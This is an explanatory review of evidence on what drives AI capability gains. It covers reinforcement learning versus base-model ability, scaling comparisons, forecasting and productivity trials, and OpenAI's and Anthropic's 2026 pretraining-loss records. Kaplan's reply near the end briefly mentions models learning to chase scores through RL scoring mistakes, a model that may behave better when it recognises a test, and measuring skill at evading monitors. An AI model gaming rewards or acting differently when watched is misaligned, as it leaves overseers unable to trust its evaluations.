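The estimate relies on several guesses. Anthropic has not confirmed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain which base models it used for o1 and o3. The method also does not account for other improvements made at the same time. A factor of ten is best read as a rough estimate of the effect on tests that suit reasoning models. Ho and Berg found almost no gain on about 10% of the tests they examined. There was little benefit on one test of creative writing and another of guessing where a photograph was taken.

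### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve new problems, or it could make solutions that the base model already finds occasionally much more common. Either would raise the score on a single attempt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these effects by giving the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

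"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning, using the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families at sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. The pattern was similar in programming and in problems with images.

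Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. In a hypothetical example, a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96% for the base model and 50% for the trained model.

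Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. On GSM8K, a school-level mathematics test, the base model solved 25 problems only rarely, but it produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base model gave a fairly high probability to solutions written by the trained model, although they checked this on only two AIME problems. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, and its new solutions came from that stronger teacher.

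Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time were limited by the base model. They left open whether much longer training would change this.

### Replies and the position in 2026

Longer training changed the result in at least one case. ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. Their own run was about six times as long, but they measured the average success rate, which cannot settle whether their model also found new strategies.

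Another reply comes from experiments in which researchers know exactly what the base model has learned. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes one by Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model to apply two functions separately but never one after the other. Reinforcement learning then gave the model the ability to combine them, which it had lacked before, and it could use this skill in new settings.

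Cheng and colleagues repeated the many-attempts test with up to 1,024 attempts per problem and found that the results varied by task. In mathematics, reinforcement learning usually raised the score with one attempt and lowered it with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding coding problems to the training reversed the effect on a set of programming contest problems.

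They also had a language model classify the strategy in each solution. Of the trained model's solutions, 12.7% used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that training created new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them. The trained model also used fewer strategies per question on average, 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, changing the frequency of existing strategies is enough to raise or lower the many-attempts score.

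In the chess study, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, it promoted some correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. This helps explain why scores with 16 attempts hardly improved in the larger models.

Cai and colleagues tried to extend what a model can solve. They found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the average score with 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied part of the new ability, so the result does not contradict Yue and colleagues, who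 had already found that distillation can extend what a model solves. But it suggests that a little help can be enough to make reinforcement learning work on harder problems.

Qu argues that the dispute has no single answer, because the effect depends on the state of the base model:

| What the base model can do | What reinforcement learning is likely to do |
|---|---|
| Carry out the steps and sometimes produce a full solution | Make the solution reliable |
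| Carry out the steps but almost never a full solution | Teach the combination, if some attempts succeed |
| Not carry out some of the steps | Little, until other training supplies them |

Qu tested the idea on three small models with artificial tasks. Some had mastered every step but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start improving them.

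No finite number of attempts can distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one, so whether reinforcement learning seems to create an ability or draw out an existing one depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a problem half the time is much more useful to a user than one that solves it once in 10,000 attempts. Whether the ability is new matters more to developers, because it affects whether they should put additional compute into the base model or into reinforcement learning. Most of the experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and much shorter training runs than frontier developers can manage.

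### Two cases from research mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Whether a smooth flow can break down in this way is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the company first ran nearly 100 agents on the related Euler equations for about 50 hours. It then ran roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form the proof checker Lean could verify. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* adds that the agents worked in groups that could communicate and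 run code.

That is 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 per second without a pause. OpenAI has not published the model's size. If it had a trillion active parameters, writing the tokens would have taken about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than training GPT-3 did. Reading the messages and earlier work would add to this, perhaps several times over. That is an enormous amount of compute for a single question, but even ten times the compute for writing would be under 3% of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

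The case suggests that a lot of inference compute, with a reliable checker, can take a model well beyond what it would achieve in one attempt. It does not show how much each part contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same model with a few agents, or an older model with 10,000, and no such comparison is public. Adding agents also helps only if some of them produce the necessary ideas, which depends on the underlying model.

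Outside information may have helped too. OpenAI started on September 1 after hearing rumours that two researchers had solved a related problem. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, says the company used their method, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen the work.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error.

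A model that makes progress on about 9% of such a list with almost no guidance must have considerable mathematical ability of its own. Because nobody had to organise a separate research campaign for each problem, this result points more towards the underlying model, including its reinforcement learning, than the Navier–Stokes case does. But even if a person wrote only a single prompt, the model may have reasoned for a very long time or made many attempts before it produced a paper. Trying 4,000 problems also uses inference compute to find the few hundred that the model can handle.

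## Comparisons across released models

Besides running controlled experiments, researchers compare the scores of released models with their size or training compute. Developers did not train these models for such comparisons, and the models differ in data, design, post-training and age as well as in scale. The comparisons can show that scale predicts ability, but they are weak evidence that scale causes it.

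### The best scores at each level of compute

The largest comparison of this kind is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues took the scores of about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025, and tested more than 2,000 others, including some released as late as March 2026. Companies and hobbyists made most of these models by post-training a few dozen base models in different ways. Zhang and colleagues assigned each version the pretraining compute of its base model.

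Versions of the same base model can have very different scores, because some post-training is poor. An average would therefore say little about what the compute makes possible. Instead, the team estimated an upper boundary for each test, a curve that 98% of the models should fall on or below:

boundary = lowest score + range / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *b* × log10(compute))))

The fitting program penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so the best fit leaves about 2% of the models above the curve. The program also prevents the curve from falling as compute increases.

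To test whether the boundary holds over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and compared each curve with the models from the next period. If methods improve, more than 2% of the newer models should beat the old curve.

| Test | What it measures | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Rose somewhat |
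| BBH | Hard puzzles from BIG-Bench | 70% | Steady |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56% | Steady |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 54% | Rose |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% | Steady |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Steady |

On the four steady tests, the share of newer models on or below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH Lvl 5, more newer models than expected scored above the curve, most clearly between the first two periods. Among the models that the team tested separately, the main exceptions to the leaderboard curve were also in mathematics, mostly at high levels of compute.

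The later periods last only three months each, so a slow improvement on the other tests could have gone undetected. There were also fewer independent cases than models. In the leaderboard data, 633 models are versions of Llama 3 8B with the same pretraining compute.

Compute improved the predictions moderately. Averaged over the six tests, the curve's error on the next period's models was 21% lower than that of a flat line, which ignores compute. This figure understates how much compute helps, because part of the error comes from the ordinary spread of weaker models below the boundary, and no curve could remove that part.

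### Why the exception for mathematics matters

Mathematics is one of the fields where frontier models have improved most. If the best score at a given level of pretraining compute keeps rising, growth in that compute cannot fully explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of base models with their post-trained versions suggests that post-training explains an important part of the rest. Base models were already close to the best score for their pretraining compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval.

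The team also estimated the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of the period the data covers. This estimate rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Small models have therefore come close to the maximum in competition mathematics but not on a test that requires more knowledge.

These figures hold size constant, but not compute. By the usual rule, a 13-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 2 trillion tokens and 2.8 × 10^24 on 36 trillion, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3. Some of the rise must come from longer training. In the same analysis, larger models still had an advantage on MATH Lvl 5 at the end of the period.

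The leaderboard's scoring may exaggerate the contrast between mathematics and the other tests. On the four steady tests, the leaderboard compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model cannot work through the problem in writing first. On MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, the model writes out a response. Training that mainly improves written reasoning would therefore raise scores in mathematics but hardly affect those on GPQA.

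A smaller comparison, which includes closed frontier models, suggests that scoring isn't the only reason. Zhang and colleagues found a clear relationship between compute and GPQA Diamond scores, but none for MATH Lvl 5 or a mock AIME. However, MATH Lvl 5 may be too easy to separate frontier models. The GPQA result could also be partly circular, because Epoch AI estimated the compute of some closed models from their scores on tests that included GPQA.

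### Training method and size

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's size predicted little about how well it made decisions under uncertainty. Language models and 46 people played a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time and the best possible strategy 68%. People succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best models.

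For 19 open-weight models, the team calculated how much of the variation in success each characteristic could explain:

| Characteristic | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Size | 9% |
| Dense or mixture-of-experts design | 42% |
| Training regime | 86% |
| Size and training regime | 89% |

"Training regime" divides the models into three groups: those that reason, those that write a short chain of thought, and those that have to answer with a single token. The groups therefore differ in inference compute as well as training. Eight models that played at both low and high reasoning effort did considerably better at high effort, although their training was the same. They gained mostly by drawing better conclusions from the results, and less by choosing better buttons to press.

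The estimate for size is also imprecise. If larger models did better, 9% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, with a 95% range of about −0.2 to 0.7 for 19 models. The study shows that training and written reasoning mattered a lot in this game, but it does not rule out a fairly strong effect of size.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) distinguish between giving the right answer and reasoning like an ideal learner. Their test uses short programs written in a language with five instructions. In one task, a model sees examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs, then predicts the program's output for a new input. In a second task, the model continues a program's output one symbol at a time.

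Because the programs are short, Ozelim and Zenil could list every possible one. For each question, they ruled out the programs that did not fit the examples, gave shorter programs more weight, and calculated the exact probability of every answer. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Fidelity measures how close the model's probabilities are to the calculated ones.

Ozelim and Zenil compared 32 models with 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters. They call these "base models", meaning distinct models, though many have had post-training. Larger models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between size and accuracy. The correlation between size and fidelity was 0.10, which could easily be chance. Its 95% range, −0.26 to 0.43, includes the 0.39 found for accuracy, so the study does not establish that size affects accuracy and fidelity differently.

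Fidelity is also a questionable measure of reasoning. Nobody told the models which programming language the calculation assumed or how it weighted the programs. The ranking of models depends almost entirely on how they predict where an output ends, and the supposed ideal predicts this poorly. After two symbols, it gives an average probability of 82% that the output is complete, although every output in the test has at least three symbols.

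The accuracy result is easier to interpret. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, where the models have more in common, a 34-fold increase in size raised accuracy by 30 percentage points. But accuracy can depend on who runs the model. On the same questions, one Gemma 4 model was right 47% of the time on local hardware and 18% of the time through Google's own service. When researchers collect scores from several providers, a difference that large could hide an effect of scale or be mistaken for one.

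### Forecasting

The answers to forecasting questions cannot leak into training data, because nobody knows them yet. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked language models for probabilities on 1,000 questions taken from prediction markets and regularly updated datasets. One question was whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%. For 200 of the questions, they also had forecasts from the public and from superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

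The Brier score measures forecasting error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.096, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. That model had seen the current market forecasts, so part of its performance came from other people's judgement.

Models with more training compute made better forecasts. The correlation between compute and the Brier score was −0.67, and each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a score about 0.028 lower. But the p-value of 0.046 implies that the correlation was based on only about nine models, and most of the compute figures for closed models are estimates. Karger and colleagues extrapolated this trend and projected that models would match superforecasters at 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a 95% range from 9.7 × 10^25 to 8.7 × 10^28, a factor of almost 900.

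The Forecasting Research Institute, which is behind the test, later projected progress from release dates instead. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best model score had improved from 0.117, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 0.102, for a version of Grok a year later. At that rate, models would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI submissions had probably already matched them.

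Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the question, but a new human round would make the comparison more convincing. The institute plans one for autumn 2026.

Parity in 2026 does not confirm the projection from compute. The projection's range is wide enough to include most plausible estimates for the largest models, and steadily improving methods would explain the trend in scores as well as increasing compute would.

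Pretraining scale may help with forecasting, but the evidence comes from a single model and is thin. GPT-4.5, which is very large and does not reason at length before answering, was the best model in the October 2025 results reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.68 between forecasting accuracy and the Epoch Capabilities Index across 23 models, but this shows only that models with greater general ability tend to forecast better.

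### Professional work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a randomised trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants did tasks from their own professions, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experts graded the work from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's $15 payment.

AI help raised earnings by $1.58 per minute on analytical tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or writing a report. The gain was $0.34 per minute on tasks that required several steps with other tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.043). However, the models worked through a chat window with limited access to tools, so the trial probably understates what they could do on multi-step tasks.

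People finished analytical tasks 10.7% faster for each year later that the model they used was released. They finished tool-using tasks 4.8% faster per year, but that speedup could be due to chance.

The trial is weaker evidence about the effect of compute. Merali assigned people to models at random, so differences in results between the groups reflect the models and not the people, but the models with more compute also differed in other ways. People using a model with ten times the compute took about 6% less time, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.31). *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier trial with 300 translators, found a larger effect, with work done 12.3% faster for each tenfold increase in compute.

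Grades for the quality of the work rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute when the models did the analytical tasks alone, but stayed near 4.35 regardless of compute when people used the models. The strongest models scored above 6 by themselves, so people were making those models' work worse. Measuring only the assisted work would have missed a large improvement in the models.

Merali also estimated how much of the yearly time saving came from compute. By release date, the total saving was 8.3% a year. Compute grew about sixfold a year. At a 6% saving per tenfold increase, that growth would save 4.8% a year, and Merali credited the remainder to better algorithms. The paper gives the split as 56% compute and 44% algorithms. The 6% figure is uncertain. More seriously, Merali obtained it without adjusting for release date, so it may already include some of the benefit of better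 algorithms.

### How release date can pass for an effect of compute

Suppose compute has no effect on test scores, better methods add 10 points every year, and developers happen to use five times as much compute each year as the year before.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10^24 | 40 |
| 2024 | 1 × 10^25 | 50 |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 60 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 70 |

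These models' scores form a perfect straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising about 14 points for each tenfold increase. A researcher who ignored the dates would conclude that compute explains all of the improvement, although in this example it has no effect. The same four scores could also occur if compute caused all of the improvement and methods never got better.

A second 2026 model, trained with only 10^25 FLOP, could help show whether methods or compute explain the difference in scores. It should score 70, like the other 2026 model, if only methods matter, and 50, like the 2024 model, if only compute matters. A real model would probably score somewhere in between.

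Zhang and colleagues also compare models with similar compute from different periods. This is more informative than a simple correlation, such as the one from ForecastBench.

Comparing models from the same year only partly solves the problem. A developer that can afford the most chips can often afford the best researchers and data too, so its models may do better for several reasons. Methods also spread between companies. Once DeepSeek published its method for training reasoning models, others could copy it, and scores could rise across the industry regardless of how much each company spent on compute.

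Related models are also not independent evidence, because they share methods and data. The sample in Guiomar and colleagues' study includes several Llama models and Centaur models, which are Llama models trained further on human decisions.

### Distillation and leaked questions

One of the models in the button game, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training an Alibaba model on reasoning generated by the much larger R1. Wrong conclusions from the evidence lowered its success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 24 for Llama 3.1 405B, which is fifty times its size.

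A chart that counts only the small model's own compute would understate the importance of scale. Distillation could also explain some of the rising boundary in mathematics.

But distillation does not explain the whole result in the button game. The small model's pretraining took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP if Alibaba used the full 36 trillion tokens. Adding the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the basis of R1, brings the total to about 5 × 10^24, which is still less than a seventh of Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10^25.

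Leaked test questions can distort the comparison in either direction. Larger models usually train on more text and memorise more of it, so leaks could make scores rise with compute even if reasoning did not improve. But a small model trained on the questions can match a much larger one. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best version scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not try to establish the cause. They used the 98th percentile instead of the top score partly to limit the effect of such results.

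They also looked for signs that questions from the February 2025 AIME had leaked into training data. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older mathematics test. Only models released after the exam could have trained on its published questions, so leaks should make those models do better than predicted. Across 90 models there was a small difference in that direction, but it could have been chance (p = 0.15). The test therefore found no clear leak, though it could not rule out a modest one.

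On an older version of the leaderboard, extra compute eventually brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests had become too old or that their questions had leaked widely. A plateau in scores on an old test is therefore poor evidence that scale has stopped helping.

### The missing closed models

The strongest models are mostly absent from these comparisons because their developers do not disclose compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public records of 62 models up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight models had a compute figure, but 19 of the 27 closed models did not, including all those from 2026. METR had measured time horizons for 26 models, all closed, and only seven of these had a compute figure.

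Costa's sample is not a complete list of models, and researchers also cannot treat its missing figures as random. Whether a figure exists depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open, and these characteristics are also related to ability.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from models well below the frontier. The boundary scores in the table above are for 10^24 FLOP, one-hundredth of Anthropic's ceiling for most of its 2026 models. If Anthropic's methods are more efficient than those behind the open-weight models, as its statement suggests, its models could lie well above the boundary that Zhang and colleagues estimated. Predictions of their abilities from compute, based on that boundary, would then be too low.

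## What the developers' own loss records show

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the compute behind most of their models secret, but both have published a record of their pretraining loss. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released figures going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed on December 4. Loss depends only on the base model, so the records help separate what pretraining added to a model's ability from what came later. Larger training runs and better methods can both lower loss, however, and the records don't distinguish between them.

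### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it kept out of the training data. In OpenAI's post, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives rounded values for the early models. Most of the exact values below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

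| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 | |
| GPT-5.5 | close to GPT-4.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

The entries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are based on thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, and the entry for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Microsoft's comparison of that model with one of its own.

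The differences look small because loss is a logarithm. GPT-4o predicted each token about as well as an even guess among 2.47 options, and GPT-6.2 Astra about as well as one among 2.14. The gap compounds with each token, so for a typical passage of 100 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the actual code a probability about 1.6 million times higher than GPT-4o does.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 4 to 10 times.

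### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki divides the making of a model into two parts. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, which also gives it latent capabilities that are hard to foresee. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring those capabilities out. If he is right, loss measures what later training can build on.

Pachocki supports this by matching abilities to losses. At a loss of about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could use written reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to train models specifically for it. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

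Another reason to prefer loss is that it still distinguishes models after tests become outdated. Models had largely saturated the tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the time of GPT-4, and most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2.

Pachocki expects further large changes when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which abilities will appear. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.732 to that range in two and a half to four months. He also thinks AI could make a sudden series of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027. He therefore proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models better.

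Pachocki lists two weaknesses of loss as a measure besides its unknown floor and its failure to register gains from written reasoning. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different text, so their losses are hard to compare. Predicting the next token is also not a task that anyone needs done, so a given loss doesn't show what a model can do. Pachocki adds in a footnote that results depend on the test data. GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code poorly because of what OpenAI trained them on, so their loss on code is a poor guide to their general ability.

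### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is useful for research and writes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it misses the effect of reinforcement learning.

Among OpenAI's models, lower loss does not reliably mean a higher AECI score. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, and o3's is only 0.002 lower, yet their AECI scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them but scores 137, 12 points below o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

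Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives or switch to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't predict tokens in order. It could also let the format of the test text differ more from that of the training text. These changes don't have to harm the model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse figure would do the developer almost no harm. To make a finished model score worse on an ability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

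The objection matters for research as well as regulation. If such choices affect loss without affecting the finished model, part of the difference in loss between two base models may not reflect ability. No developer had a reason to inflate its loss before anyone proposed a limit, so the published figures probably weren't distorted deliberately, but training changes made for other reasons could still have affected them.

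Kaplan's last objection, about safety, is that developers who could not improve their base models would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller ones. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to pursue scores in ways nobody intended. Kaplan also presents evidence that stronger base models are easier to align. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the automated misalignment score (lower is better) was 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest model. Kaplan calls this preliminary, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

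He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### What each kind of training added

Comparing GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 roughly separates OpenAI's gains from scale from its gains from training models to reason at length. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o, but OpenAI didn't train it to reason at length. o3 had that training, and its base model predicted code about as well as GPT-4o's.

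| AECI | No long reasoning | Trained to reason at length |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137 | no model published |

A better base model adds 10 points (first column), while reasoning training adds 22 (first row). For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's public version of the scale. The small difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 hardly affects the result, because if a fall of 0.028 adds 10 points, a fall of 0.002 would add only 0.7.

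OpenAI revised its ordinary post-training in the nine months between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so pretraining may account for less than the full 10 points. The 22 points for o3 also include the effect of thinking for longer on each question, which uses more inference compute. Ho and Berg attributed about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain from reasoning to longer thinking.

The missing result, for a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5, would be the most useful evidence on the disagreement. If the two improvements added up, the model would score 159. A higher score would mean that reinforcement learning gets more out of a better base model, as Shen and colleagues found in their chess experiments, and would support Pachocki's view of loss as a measure of potential. A score near 149 would mean that the better base model hardly mattered after reasoning training.

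Kaplan's comparison therefore shows that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, but it doesn't show that o3 could have reached 149 from a weaker base model. Pachocki himself had said that written reasoning improves ability without lowering loss. The two men disagree more about what a limit should measure than about how the models improved.

### The Claude figures

Anthropic's record runs from Claude 1 to an unreleased model that was its most capable internal system in November 2026. The values below come from an article by 机器之心. It dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gives the model's release date as November 9.

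| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
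| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so Claude's lower loss (0.237, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra) doesn't mean that it predicts better. For the AECI scores, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which probably raises Claude's scores relative to OpenAI's. According to the web page *Epoch AI*, the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal to Anthropic, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

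The results from the three Sonnet models support Kaplan. The models' losses are nearly identical, but the last model scored 10.5 points higher than the first. Most of that gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the three that could reason at length before answering.

The 2026 models fit Pachocki's view better. Seven of them have both a loss figure and a score, and in 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the remaining pair, Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than the August internal model despite a higher loss. But release date predicts the scores about as well, because loss and post-training were both improving from month to month.

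The size of the gain doesn't closely match the drop in loss either. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, and the score rose by 4.8 points. If pretraining were responsible for most of each gain, the second gain should have been much larger than the first.

### When loss and ability moved

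Reductions in loss and gains in ability did not speed up at about the same time, though they should have if loss were the main influence on ability. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, and a similar but smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon to October 2024. OpenAI's loss was almost flat then. thezvi concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

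The flat stretch partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to release. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have such similar losses that they may share a base model, and each new model built on an old base adds another point at the same height. OpenAI had reached a lower loss by February 2025 with GPT-4.5, but that model was expensive to run. Pretraining can also improve while the loss stays flat, because a developer can use better methods to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. The record shows that ability could rise without lower loss, but not that pretraining had stopped working.

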